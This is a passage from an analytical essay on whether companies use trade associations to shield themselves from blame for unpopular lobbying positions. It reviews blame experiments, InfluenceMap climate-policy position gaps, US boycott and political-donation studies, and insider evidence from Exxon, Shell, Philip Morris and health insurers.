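Using an intermediary can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame?*, the decider always made the decision, but a spokesperson sometimes announced it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair decisions if the spokesperson announced them. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. Delegating only the announcement can therefore have the opposite effect from delegating the decision itself.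 If a company is widely known to control its association, people might see the association as only a spokesperson, and the company could do better by speaking for itself.

### When people think about the motive

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, studied companies instead of players in a game. They based their main scenario on a 2005 deal in which the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation. Ovation then raised the price, which increased some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. Merck continued to manufacture the drugs.

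In the scenario, a large company sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some participants read that it raised the price to $9, and others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. They then rated the large company's behaviour from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). The company scored 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, although patients paid more after the sale.

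When participants saw the two cases side by side, they reversed their judgment and, on average, considered the sale somewhat worse. The same reversal occurred in scenarios about a property developer and toxic waste, and about a power company that reduced its pollution controls. People seem to judge indirect harm more leniently when they see it alone, but to focus on the size of the harm when they can compare cases.

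Participants might have been lenient because they thought that the large company hadn't foreseen the price rise or couldn't have stopped it. Paharia and colleagues checked this with 518 residents of Kentucky, this time using a price of $9 in every version:

| What the large company did | How unethical (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sold the rights to a company that raised the price | 5.85 |
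| Sold the rights, knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 |
| Hired another company to sell the drug at the higher price under that company's name | 6.62 |

Even when the large company controlled the price by contract, participants judged it less harshly than when it raised the price openly. But a smaller group of 43 people, who rated all four versions together, judged the company about as harshly when it knew about the price rise or controlled it as when it acted openly. They were more lenient only when the company's knowledge and control were unclear.

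In the experiment most relevant to buffering, the large company sold the rights knowing that the price would rise, and participants read that it might have done so to avoid bad press. Those who read this before judging the company gave it 5.42, where higher scores are harsher judgments. Those who read it only afterwards gave it 4.40, and a company that raised the price openly got 6.36. Thinking about the motive thus removed roughly half of the benefit of acting indirectly.

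This suggests that accusing a company of buffering can weaken the buffer, whether or not the accusation is true. Toenshoff's respondents learned that an association had lobbied, but nobody suggested to them that a particular airline was hiding behind it. A campaign group might provoke a stronger reaction if it named the company, described its influence in the association and explained why it would want to stay out of sight. The reaction would probably still be milder than if the company had openly opposed the policy, since in this experiment the motive removed only part of the leniency.

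Ethical judgments may also have little effect on what people buy. In a final experiment, participants said how likely they were to hire a cleaner for less than the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 3.05 for hiring the cleaner directly at $7 an hour and 3.61 for paying a cleaning firm $6.50. The difference is small and narrowly misses statistical significance, and the lower price could explain some of it.

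### Groups that nobody has heard of

Unfamiliar sponsors can also make a political message more persuasive. In a survey experiment published in 2015, participants saw a fictional attack advertisement sponsored by either a candidate or an unknown group. Some also learned about the group's donors, either from news reports or from a disclaimer in the advertisement. The advertisement was more effective when the unknown group sponsored it, but information about the donors removed this advantage. After disclosure, groups with many small donors did no better than groups with a few large ones.

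The experiment measured how well the attack worked, not whether anyone blamed the donors. But it gives companies another reason to work through a group. Even a company with no reputation to protect might use an unfamiliar name if it expected legislators or voters to be more receptive to it. Trade associations probably benefit less from this than unknown groups do, because people can tell from a name like Airlines for Europe which industry is paying.

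### What happens after exposure

A company that stays in the background also has to consider what would happen if its role became public. Some evidence comes from leaks about secret political donations, where researchers have used share prices to measure how investors reacted. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market in the days around the leak, and call the difference between the actual and estimated movement an abnormal return.

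In September 2014, after an accidental disclosure, the New York Times named 91 companies that had given money to a nonprofit controlled by the Republican Governors Association. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied the 66 that were publicly traded. Their abnormal stock returns were positive on average, especially for companies that were in heavily regulated industries or had previously donated to candidates. Abnormal returns were negative for companies whose shareholders had recently proposed a resolution asking them to disclose their political spending.

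The average gain is surprising if secrecy was valuable, because the companies had just lost it. Leiponen, who summarised the study for the Strategic Management Society, calls explaining the gain the study's greatest challenge. Werner argues that investors took the donations as a sign that the companies had access to governors and their senior staff. Investors may have cared more about that access than about keeping it secret.

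Minefee, McDonnell and Werner repeated the exercise in 2021 with a leak from a more controversial group, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators. In 2011 a whistleblower helped a watchdog group publish the names of ALEC's corporate sponsors. Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions* reports that more than 59 percent of the 169 publicly traded sponsors had negative returns afterwards. The average loss ranged from 0.06 to 2.66 percent, depending on the period measured. About half of all companies trail the market in any short period, so 59 percent is modestly higher than usual.

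Werner attributes the contrast to the two groups' reputations. ALEC was under attack at the time over its charitable status and its positions on voter registration and "stand your ground" gun laws, and investors feared that the controversy would damage its sponsors' reputations. The governors' association faced no comparable controversy. This explanation is plausible, but the two events also differed in other ways, such as the year, the kind of group and the companies involved.

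Both studies found that companies did worse if their shareholders had already filed resolutions asking them to disclose their political spending, which makes this result more dependable. In the ALEC leak, investors also reacted more negatively when a donation conflicted with the political views of most of the company's employees, as at Amazon and General Mills, probably because they expected trouble with retention and recruitment. They were more forgiving of companies with a good record of social responsibility, even though the donations could make those companies seem hypocritical. Texas McCombs quotes Werner's explanation that these companies had built up goodwill and that investors probably assumed a rational reason for the donation.

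All of this concerns secret donations and how investors react to them. Membership of a trade association is often public, and investors may welcome political influence that customers would resent. Werner suggests that companies consider lobbying on their own or through trade associations instead, because people see these methods as more above board. If so, news that a company pays an association's dues should harm it less than news of a donation to ALEC. Proof that the company had pushed for the association's position would be more serious. In Toenshoff's experiment, respondents who knew only about the association didn't turn away from either airline, but when they knew that one airline had lobbied alongside it, the share choosing the other airline rose by about 21 percentage points.

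## Do companies leave unpopular positions to their associations in practice?

Toenshoff's experiment suggests that an association can protect a company from its customers' blame, but companies may not use associations this way. Researchers have looked for evidence that they do by comparing the public positions of companies and their associations, mostly on climate policy. Others have studied how US companies change their political activity when their reputations are at risk, but these studies can't show what the companies ask of their associations.

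### How to measure a position gap

The main data on gaps between companies' positions and those of their associations come from LobbyMap, a public database of climate policy ratings run by the think tank InfluenceMap. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 associations. *LobbyMap Methodology* explains how InfluenceMap rates them.

Staff collect public evidence of what each organisation wants, such as responses to government consultations, statements by chief executives, websites, news reports and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They score each item from -2 for opposing a policy to 2 for strongly supporting it, with 0 for an unclear or mixed position. They usually judge positions against the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. If a government has made a specific proposal consistent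 with those findings, they score support for that proposal instead.

InfluenceMap puts the scores into a grid with a row for each of 13 topics, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy, and a column for each type of source. It gives more weight to recent and important items and excludes evidence more than five years old. Among the sources, consultation responses and statements by senior managers carry the most weight. InfluenceMap converts the weighted total to a score from 0 to 100. It treats scores above 75 as broad support for policies that would meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and scores below 50 as misalignment with them that becomes more serious as the score falls.

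InfluenceMap scores associations in the same way. It then averages the scores of all the associations a company belongs to, giving more weight to powerful associations and to those the company is closely tied to. It rates the strength of each tie from 1 to 10. The rating is higher if the company has a seat on the association's board or the association has few members, and lower if the company publicly disagrees with the association on climate. The position gap is the company's own score minus this average.

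The supporting material for *Collective Irresponsibility* lists scores for some of the companies:

| Company | Own score | Associations' score | Gap | Consumer-facing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 88 | 62 | 26 | Yes |
| Apple | 86 | 64 | 22 | Yes |
| easyJet | 73 | 54 | 19 | Yes |
| IKEA | 80 | 75 | 5 | Yes |
| Alstom | 82 | 63 | 19 | No |
| Novo Nordisk | 79 | 60 | 19 | No |
| Ørsted | 78 | 79 | -1 | No |
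| Peabody | 19 | 34 | -15 | No |

Alstom, which makes trains, has the same gap as easyJet between its own position on climate policy and its associations', although no passenger can punish it by switching to another train maker. Peabody, a coal company, is more hostile to climate policy under its own name than its associations are. A single company's gap is therefore weak evidence for or against buffering, and researchers need to compare groups of companies.

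### How silence can create a gap

If InfluenceMap finds no evidence for a cell in the grid, it leaves the cell out and gives its weight to other cells, so silence doesn't count against a company. The invented example below shows the possible effect of saying nothing on one topic. It weights every topic equally and converts the average so that -2 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 100.

| Topic | Company | Association |
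|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 1 | 1 |
| Energy efficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon tax | Silent | -2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |
| Score out of 100 | 75 | 50 |

The company has a gap of 25 points even though it has never contradicted its association. If it had opposed the carbon tax as openly as the association did, both would have scored 50. Silence can also lower a company's score. If the company had opposed the tax but said nothing about renewable energy, its average would have been -0.5 and its score 37.5, below the association's 50.

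InfluenceMap separately rates how active each organisation is on climate policy, from 0 to 100, and doesn't score the positions of those below 5. A company that left climate policy entirely to its associations would therefore have no measurable gap, and a study of gaps would exclude it.

Public disagreement can also make a gap look smaller. If a company denounces the most hostile association it belongs to, its tie to that association weakens, so the association counts for less in the average and the average improves.

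### Wider gaps among consumer-facing companies

Toenshoff used InfluenceMap's scores for more than 450 large companies, about 38 percent of them consumer-facing. The consumer-facing companies had a wider gap than the others, as the theory predicts.

The gap between companies' scores and their associations' scores was on average more than 7 points wider for consumer-facing companies than for other companies, which scored about the same as their associations. This is a sizeable difference, since the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they typically vary, is about 13. When the analysis leaves out the financial sector, consumer-facing companies scored about 9 points above their associations and other companies about 1 point above.

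Climate policy costs some industries more than others, so Toenshoff also compared companies within the same sector, such as carmakers with makers of car parts, or Apple with the business software company SAP. The difference fell to about 5 points, partly because sectors with only one type of company, such as retailing and mining, drop out of the comparison.

The result doesn't depend much on how Toenshoff classified companies. One alternative version counts borderline cases, such as oil companies that sell some petrol to drivers, as half consumer-facing. Another excludes companies that rarely engage with climate policy. Across the alternatives in the supporting material for *Collective Irresponsibility*, the difference ranges from 6.7 to 7.9 points overall and from 3.6 to 5 points within sectors.

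### Disagreement and silence

A gap can come from disagreement or silence, so Toenshoff examined the two separately, using the 11 policy topics and leaving out two about transparency. In 4,338 cases, at least one of a company's associations had taken a position on a topic. The company had also taken a position in 3,610 of those cases.

When companies and their associations had both taken a position, consumer-facing companies were greener than the average of their associations 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other companies. Even companies without retail customers were usually greener, and Toenshoff points out that they also have investors and employees who may care about the climate.

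These companies are greener than their associations on most topics but have almost the same total score. The percentages count how often a company is greener and ignore the size of the difference, so a few large differences in the other direction can cancel out many small ones in the total. The totals also give some topics and associations more weight than others.

The next table shows how often companies stayed silent on a topic, depending on the average position of their associations. For example, consumer-facing companies whose associations were hostile to a climate policy stayed silent on it about a third of the time.

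| Associations' average position | Consumer-facing companies silent | Other companies silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile (-1.5) | 33.5% | 26% |
| Neutral (0) | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| Friendly (1.5) | 4% | 10.5% |
| Hostile minus friendly | 29.5 points | 15.5 points |

These figures are estimates from a straight line that Toenshoff fitted to all the cases for each group, not counts of companies whose associations scored exactly -1.5 or 1.5.

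The neutral row shows that consumer-facing companies aren't unusually quiet in general. They are silent more often than other companies when their associations take an unpopular position, and less often when the position is popular. A company that stayed silent only to save money would have no reason to treat popular and unpopular positions differently.

Other companies also distinguish between hostile and friendly cases, but the difference is 14 points larger for consumer-facing companies. That extra difference is the part that fear of consumers might explain. Its size is quite uncertain, because Toenshoff's standard error implies a plausible range of about 1 to 27 points. The data are therefore better evidence that an extra difference exists than of how large it is.

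### What the pattern can show

Toenshoff does not interpret these results as causal. Companies that sell to the public differ from other companies in many ways that could affect what they say about climate policy.

A company can stay silent on its association's unpopular positions and speak up for the popular ones, as the theory predicts, without buffering, because it may not favour the unpopular positions. For example, steelmakers might persuade a general business association to fight a carbon tax. A supermarket chain in the association doesn't want to defeat the tax, which would cost it little, so it says nothing. When the association later supports renewable energy, the supermarket publicly does the same because this is cheap and good for its image.

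The pattern remains when Toenshoff accounts for differences between sectors and regions, which makes this explanation less likely. A carmaker and a maker of car parts have more similar interests than a supermarket and a steelmaker. But they still have different costs, and the data don't show what either privately wanted.

The results are therefore good evidence that companies stay silent more often when blame would hurt them more. They are weaker evidence that silent companies agreed with their associations, and they don't show that any company asked its association to speak for it.

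Consumer-facing companies also took a position of their own in about two-thirds of cases, even when their associations were hostile. The true share could be lower. Toenshoff expects the data to understate strategic silence because each topic combines many policies. For example, if a company praises a carbon tax in Canada but says nothing while its association fights one in the EU, both count as taking a position on carbon taxes.

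Combining policies can also create false disagreements, because a company that supports the Canadian tax and an association that opposes the European one might agree about both taxes.

### How far to trust the scores

InfluenceMap openly criticizes the fossil fuel industry, so it might score opponents of climate policy harshly. Its *Responsible Climate Lobbying* states that undue influence from fossil fuel interests is "warping our politics and our economies". InfluenceMap describes itself as a think tank that takes no positions on government policy, and it calls its method policy-neutral because it compares the positions it scores with outside benchmarks.

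If the scorers were equally harsh on everyone, companies and associations would both score lower, but the gap between them would stay about the same. Scoring bias would produce Toenshoff's results only if the scorers favoured consumer-facing companies over their associations more than they favoured other companies over theirs.

A more plausible problem is that companies and associations discuss policy at different levels of detail. An association might send the government 30 pages of comments that support a draft law but with major caveats that would weaken it, which InfluenceMap scores as -1. A clothing brand might only write on its website that it supports the law, which earns a score of 1. InfluenceMap gives websites less weight than consultation responses, but if the brand never responds to consultations, the weight for those responses moves to the evidence that is available. The brand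 could then look greener than its association even if the two agree on everything.

This would only partly undermine the findings. A company that makes popular general statements while its association argues for unpopular details may well be buffering. But the 72 percent figure would include many cases where the company was vaguer than its association rather than more supportive of climate policy.

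Companies may also manage their InfluenceMap scores. Some of the corporate lobbyists Toenshoff interviewed knew about the group's work, and a company that knows what the group counts as evidence can publish more of it.

The companies aren't a random sample either. InfluenceMap prefers very large companies and sectors that matter for emissions, such as energy, transport and heavy industry. It has so far concentrated on North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The sample is suitable for testing a theory about large companies, but activists watch these companies more closely than most, which gives them unusually good reasons to avoid blame. The results may therefore overstate how often an ordinary large company leaves unpopular positions to its associations.

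### Evidence from another issue

There is less evidence outside climate policy. The closest parallel concerns an EU law, adopted in 2024, that requires large companies to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental abuses. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to weaken it, for instance by limiting the checks to direct suppliers.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises findings from Social LobbyMap, a project that analyses lobbying on the law. Trade associations generally opposed the law more than individual companies did, and they lobbied much more intensively. Food and clothing companies were among the law's strongest supporters. Nestlé, Unilever and L'Oréal publicly disagreed with some of their own associations.

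The contrast was especially clear in France, where half of the business responses favoured the law but six out of seven associations lobbied against it, according to Social Europe's *EU business lobbying on sustainability exposed*. Some prominent Spanish companies supported the law, but none of the Italian companies in the study did, so a company's home country may affect its position as well as its customers.

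These findings show that the gap between companies and associations also exists outside climate policy. They are weaker evidence of buffering than Toenshoff's, because ordinary disagreement within associations would also produce a gap. The members that stayed silent are more interesting than open dissenters like Nestlé, but a list of supporters and dissenters can't show which silent members agreed with the association.

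### US companies that fear for their reputations

Researchers in the United States have instead asked whether companies avoid visible political activity when they worry about their reputations. Sumner argues in *The Cost of Doing Politics* (2022) that fear of a public backlash changes the form of companies' political advocacy.

Sumner identified the companies that worry by looking for mentions of social media or damage to their reputation in their 10-Ks, the annual reports in which US public companies must describe the risks they face. Sumner compared these reports with records of federal lobbying and of donations by political action committees (PACs) that share a company's name. A company's PAC collects money from people such as its executives and shareholders and gives it to candidates.

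Companies that mentioned these risks were less likely to lobby directly or to donate through a PAC under their own name. They may have hidden their political activity, or they may have done less of it. A mention in a 10-K is also an imperfect sign of worry, since cautious lawyers may list risks that managers rarely think about.

The lobbying and donation records only show what these companies avoided, so Sumner used interviews to find out what they did instead. The interviews provided strong evidence that companies take deliberate steps to hide their advocacy, and somewhat weaker evidence that they try to make it more palatable.

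### What companies do after a boycott

Boycotts provide better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare the same company before and after its reputation comes under attack. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, searched the six largest US newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2007. They matched 203 boycotted companies with 203 similar ones in the same industries that had not been boycotted, and compared PAC donations in the quarters before and after each boycott. Only one of the boycotts they found was about a company's political activity.

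After a boycott, the boycotted companies' PACs gave less than those of the matched companies. McDonnell and Werner report a fall of about 1.6 percent, but their regression results imply a much larger one, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The share of the boycotted companies' donations that politicians refunded also roughly doubled, rising by 1.6 percentage points relative to the matched companies.

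McDonnell and Werner also predicted that a brand or subsidiary would buffer its parent company, because politicians may not know who owns it. Refunds rose by 2 percentage points when activists targeted a parent company. When they targeted a single brand or subsidiary, refunds rose by less than 1 point, which could easily have been due to chance. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

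McDonnell and Werner's *Into the Dark* found that after a boycott, the company's PAC gave less, but its chief executive gave more personally and the company spent more on lobbying. Werner told Brooks in *Q&A*, a McCombs School of Business interview, that donations by chief executives' apparent relatives followed a similar pattern. The researchers identified these relatives by matching donors' surnames and addresses to those of the chief executives.

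### Do these findings agree?

Sumner found that worried companies were less likely to lobby directly, but McDonnell and Werner found that boycotted companies spent more on lobbying. Federal reports disclose direct lobbying under the company's name, so the boycotted companies seem to have become more visible when they had the most reason to hide.

One explanation is that the companies were hiding their links to particular politicians, which appear in donation records but not in lobbying reports. Werner explained to Brooks that a company at the time could simply report that it had lobbied the Senate on tax issues. A senator could therefore refuse a boycotted company's donation but still listen to its lobbyists without attracting attention.

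The studies also make different comparisons. Sumner compared whether different companies lobbied at all, while McDonnell and Werner tracked how much the same companies spent on lobbying over time. A company that fears publicity might never hire a lobbyist, but one that already has lobbyists and is in the newspapers because of a boycott has less to lose by giving them more work.

A company can also lobby under its own name for an unpopular position and disclose only its interest in the subject. This protects the company less than staying out of the records and leaving the subject to an association, but it still makes the position harder to attribute.

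The findings are therefore compatible and suggest that US companies make their political activity harder to trace when their reputations are at risk. But neither the lobbying nor the donation records show whether companies turned to trade associations. Shanor and colleagues think companies with poor reputations might do so, but they consider such a shift too hard to trace. Some of the extra lobbying spending could be association dues, which the reported totals include.

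Shanor and colleagues doubt that associations are central to US companies' political activity. They argue that companies do most of it individually, that most associations consist of competitors who struggle to agree on positions, and that most industry associations don't focus on politics. They recognise that broad groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce are politically influential.

These are good reasons to doubt that buffering explains most corporate political activity. They are less persuasive about the few unpopular positions where a company would want a buffer, because even competitors can agree to fight a rule that would be expensive for all of them.

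The US evidence is also fairly old. The boycotts ended in 2007, and Shanor and colleagues deliberately studied the period before *Citizens United*, the January 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed companies to spend their own money on elections. In that earlier period, companies had fewer hidden channels, so the records missed less. Since the decision, companies have been able to give money to a trade association that spends it on elections, and they have to disclose the donation only if they earmark it for that purpose. A company that faces a boycott today therefore has more ways to conceal its political activity than the companies in these studies did.

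## What have insiders and internal records revealed about motive?

Position scores and lobbying reports can show that a company stayed quiet while its association lobbied, but not why. The people who know why rarely have a reason to say. The little direct evidence comes from researchers' interviews, a secret recording, tax records, and documents that companies had to give to courts or Congress.

### What companies say when asked

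Toenshoff interviewed corporate lobbyists and association representatives while researching the theory. They were very worried about a public backlash against their lobbying, and one association representative described member companies as "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react. This supports the second of the four conditions for buffering, that owning a position would hurt a company, or at least that companies believe it would. But association staff have some reason to stress their members' fear, since it helps justify the dues. The interviews also don't link the fear to any specific position that a company left to its association.

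Companies that answer on the record tend to say they disagree with their associations. In 2013 CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from companies for investors, asked companies whether they agreed with their trade associations on climate policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *Tricks of the Trade* (2014) that nine of the 15 companies that acknowledged a seat on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers called their own position "mixed" or "inconsistent" compared with the association's. But most of the companies publicly listed as board members of four large associations didn't mention their seats to CDP.

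Some of the nine may have argued against NAM's position and lost, while others may have helped shape the position they were disowning. Both groups had reason to give the same answer because investors would read it.

### Exxon's lobbyist

Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for ExxonMobil, spoke less guardedly in a May 2021 video call with undercover reporters posing as recruiters looking for a Washington lobbyist. The reporters were from Unearthed, a journalistic organisation affiliated with Greenpeace. Unearthed based its series *Inside Exxon's playbook* on the recording, and Channel 4 News in Britain broadcast parts of the recording on 30 June and 1 July.

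McCoy said Exxon preferred its associations to face the hostile questions at congressional hearings. "We don't want it to be us," he said, and he called the associations "the whipping boy" for some members of Congress (Common Dreams, 2021). Lee and Cama (2021) report in *New Exxon sting video reveals more energy lobbying tactics* that Representative Katie Porter had earlier asked Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, and other oil executives to testify, without success.

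McCoy gave more detail about PFAS, a class of long-lasting chemicals that scientists have linked to liver damage and cancer. Exxon used them in firefighting foam and some of its products, and members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to restrict them or clean them up. He told Unearthed that Exxon had pushed its associations, including the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas association, and the American Chemistry Council, to say things about PFAS that it didn't want to say itself. He said companies gave their views in private meetings and the associations then went to Congress, so that "it's just associations, no companies". If people connected Exxon with PFAS, he said, "it becomes the ExxonMobil chemical and that is just going to hurt the effort".

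The Hill's *Exxon lobbyist says it pushed trade groups to 'be out front'* reports that an Exxon spokesman condemned the statements and said the company doesn't manufacture PFAS, though it uses them in some products. API replied that it is open about who sits on its board and where the industry stands. In *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*, Woods called the recorded comments "disturbing and inaccurate". He also told CBS News that neither McCoy nor a former colleague, whom the reporters had also recorded, had ever helped develop the company's policy positions. McCoy apologised and said his statements didn't represent those positions. He no longer worked for Exxon by late September (Hiar, 2021, *Exxon splits with lobbyist who divulged climate strategy*).

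McCoy had reason to impress people who might offer him work, and he seems to have exaggerated. For example, he boasted that a government study had calmed the PFAS debate. But Lee and Cama point out that the Environmental Protection Agency was working on limits on PFAS in drinking water, and a House committee advanced a PFAS bill the month after he spoke.

McCoy's account of how Exxon used its associations deserves more weight because lobbying Congress was his job and he didn't expect his remarks to become public. Woods replied that McCoy hadn't developed the company's positions, but a lobbyist can know how a company presents a position without having developed it.

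If the account is accurate, the first three conditions hold. Exxon wanted to hold off stricter rules, thought its name would be a liability, and therefore let associations speak for it. But in the PFAS case, McCoy feared harm to the lobbying campaign. He expected Exxon's bad reputation to turn Congress against the chemicals, whereas Toenshoff's theory is about an unpopular position turning customers against the company. McCoy's remark about hearings is closer to the theory, since the associations were there to take anger that would otherwise be directed at Exxon.

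There is less evidence for the fourth condition, that audiences blame the company less. McCoy claimed that nobody knew Exxon made products containing PFAS, which would mean the tactic had worked, but the only evidence for this is his word. The recording made the tactic harder to use. NPR (2021) reported that Representative Ro Khanna responded by promising to call the chief executives themselves and subpoena any who refused. The U.S. House of Representatives (2021) lists Woods as the first witness at the hearing that October.

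In the most widely quoted part of the recording, McCoy described Exxon's support for a carbon tax as a useful talking point, because he was sure that no such tax would pass. Woods insists that the support is sincere. Either way, Exxon was speaking in its own name, so this part of the recording isn't about buffering.

### Shell's "way out"

The October hearing was part of an investigation in which the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed records from Exxon, Chevron, Shell, BP, API and the US Chamber of Commerce. Democratic staff of that committee and the Senate Budget Committee published their findings in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024). One email they obtained is a clearer case of a company protecting its own image.

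When Washington State voted in 2018 on whether to put a price on carbon emissions, Shell publicly supported carbon pricing in general. In an email that year, a Shell media manager wrote that the company had wanted to remain a global champion of carbon pricing while "appearing neutral" on the vote, although many people in the industry and at Shell thought the measure was flawed. If asked, Shell could say that it supported carbon pricing, would let the voters decide, and wasn't contributing to the campaign against the measure.

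The public then learned that money Shell had given to the Western States Petroleum Association was going directly to that campaign. The media manager admitted that Shell had lost its "way out". The company prepared a statement acknowledging its opposition and promising no further contributions to the association's campaign.

The email is stronger evidence than the Exxon recording because the manager was writing inside the company and had no recruiter to impress. It supports the first two conditions: people at Shell disliked the measure, and open opposition would have endangered an image the company valued. It also shows that Shell planned to use the distance the association gave it. But a media manager may not have known why Shell paid the association. The email doesn't show whether the people who approved the money did so to avoid blame, or had other reasons and found the association useful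 for that too.

BP, by contrast, spent $13 million to defeat the same measure, and a later internal memo refers to the criticism that followed. BP had estimated that the measure would cost it $38 million in profits by 2020 and $137 million by 2035, so it may have had too much at stake to stay in the background.

The later memo was about a county's plan to make one of BP's refineries cut its emissions. BP budgeted $300,000 for its own campaign against the plan, and the Western States Petroleum Association was to spend another $200,000 on behalf of its members. BP's staff noted the risk of criticism but expected it to be mild, because they didn't think the major environmental groups would get involved. BP weighed the likely blame, as Toenshoff's theory assumes companies do, and judged it low enough to speak out.

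The committees' staff conclude more broadly that oil companies use associations to lobby for unpopular proposals "that they do not want to be associated with". Some of their other evidence fits the general finding that large members lead their associations, but doesn't show that members use them to hide unpopular positions. In 2018, for example, Woods became chairman of API's board and told its members that a coming meeting would assess API's strengths and possible improvements, based on "an ExxonMobil view".

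### Philip Morris and its "baggage"

Lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to release more than 14 million internal documents, which the University of California, San Francisco keeps in a searchable archive. One is the script of a March 1993 presentation by Tina Walls, who ran state government affairs for Philip Morris. SourceWatch's *Philip Morris's "grasstops" government relations* reproduces parts of it.

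Walls explained that the company tried to stay out of the media on taxes, smoking bans and marketing restrictions, and built coalitions of other groups to "carry our baggage" on these issues. She said restaurant owners spoke on smoking bans, retailers on the minimum age for buying cigarettes, and the Association of National Advertisers on marketing restrictions, while the Committee Against Regressive Taxation worked on cigarette taxes.

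At a Philip Morris conference in 1984, a speaker from the company's marketing department told staff to invent new "coalitions, associations, institutes" where none existed, according to SourceWatch's *Dealing with the Issues Indirectly*. When Massachusetts and Vermont considered making cigarette companies disclose the ingredients in their cigarettes, Philip Morris worked through third parties to assemble businesses and trade associations that would argue against the idea.

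The presentation makes clear that Philip Morris favoured these positions and deliberately left others to argue for them. Walls explained that outside groups "carry more credibility than our company and have no apparent vested interest". Like McCoy on PFAS, she was mainly worried that the company's name would weaken the argument. The word "baggage" suggests that she also saw the positions as a burden on the company, but she didn't say what it would lose by defending them.

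Philip Morris could hardly have hoped to hide its opposition to cigarette taxes, which anyone could have guessed, and its customers were smokers who might well have agreed. It gained more from having a restaurant owner make the case than from concealing its own view. Many of its allies had their own interests, and their members weren't competing cigarette makers who would share the blame. The case is good evidence that a company can deliberately recruit associations to speak in its place, but it isn't a clear example of a company using them to protect its reputation.

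### The insurers and the Chamber

The largest known sums come from the fight over President Obama's health reform. In 2009 America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' main association, pledged general support for reform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHIP donated $86M to lobby against health reform law*. Insurers objected to parts of the legislation but talked with the White House and the Democrats who were writing it. Meanwhile the US Chamber of Commerce ran a large advertising campaign against the bill, which it presented as being on behalf of business in general.

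Reporters took almost three years to trace the money:

- In January 2010 *National Journal* reported that six large insurers, including Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealth, had given between $10 million and $20 million for the Chamber's advertisements. AHIP had asked for the money and passed it on. The report relied on two health care lobbyists, as KFF Health News' *Major Insurers Funded Chamber Of Commerce Ads Attacking Health Bills* notes.
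- In November 2010 Bloomberg found a much larger figure in tax records. The Chamber had received $86.2 million from a single group in 2009. Tax forms don't have to name the donor, but a person briefed on the payment identified it as AHIP, Columbia Journalism Review (2010) explains.
- In June 2012 National Journal, in *AHIP Gave More Than $100 Million to Chamber's Efforts*, added $16.2 million that AHIP had given in 2010, during the final push to stop the bill. The total was $102.4 million.

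The 2009 payment made up more than 40 percent of the contributions the Chamber received that year. The Chamber didn't dispute that it had spent the money on health care. It told reporters that the funds went to "advance a market-based health care system" and to advocate reform that would improve access and lower costs, according to Raw Story (2010).

*National Journal* concluded that the payments let insurers publicly support reform while privately funding its leading opponent. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of payments, but the tax records, unlike the Shell email, contain no explanation from anyone who made the decision.

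AHIP's open opposition to parts of the bill also complicates the story. By October 2009 it was running television advertisements in ten states that warned older people of cuts to their benefits, and it was attacking the plan for a government-run insurer, according to KFF Health News' *AHIP, Chamber Of Commerce Ramp Up Opposition To Health Reform*. Anyone who followed the debate that autumn knew that insurers disliked much of the bill, but not that they were paying for so much of the Chamber's campaign.

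It is also unclear whose reputation the arrangement protected. If Aetna or Cigna had only wanted to keep its brand out of the argument, AHIP alone could have done that. Sending the money on to the Chamber hid the role of AHIP, which needed the goodwill of the Democrats it was negotiating with. An association may have little to fear from consumers, but it has to care what legislators think of it if it wants to negotiate with them.

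The insurers may also have paid the Chamber because employers were more sympathetic messengers. Whatever the motive, the case fits secret funding better than buffering, because the insurers were protected only as long as nobody knew they had paid.

### Why these cases can't show how common buffering is

The Exxon and Shell evidence shows that some people inside large companies have seen trade associations as a way to keep the company's name off an unpopular position. It can't show how many companies do this, because the cases weren't chosen at random.

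Greenpeace told Lee and Cama that Unearthed's staff use deception only when they already have evidence for a suspicion. The tobacco documents became public because people sued an industry that was already notorious. Congress subpoenaed oil companies because its members believed the companies had misled the public. Oil and tobacco companies also have unusually bad reputations, so they have more reason than most companies to let somebody else speak for them.

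The choice of documents also adds bias. A Shell spokesperson complained in The Hill's *Senate, House Dems* that the committees' staff had highlighted a "handful" of the nearly 90,000 documents Shell provided. The staff were looking for misconduct and had little reason to publish an email in which a company asked its association to drop an unpopular campaign. But the staff also accuse the companies and associations of withholding or heavily redacting more than 4,000 documents, which could include worse examples or nothing of interest. The tobacco archive is less prone to this bias because researchers can search it themselves, but it covers only one industry.

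The small number of known cases doesn't mean that buffering is rare. Shell's plan came to light because a media manager had to explain in writing why it had failed. A company that says nothing while its association lobbies may never have to write down its reasons, and it doesn't need a prepared answer if nobody asks about its position.

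## What else could explain the gap, and how can the explanations be told apart?

InfluenceMap found that in 2025 more than half of 200 large European companies lobbied at least partly in line with the goals of the Paris Agreement, but only 12 percent of industry associations did. e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds* offers two explanations for the gap. Associations may prioritize the loudest opponents of climate policy, or companies may be sending their unsavoury requests through associations.

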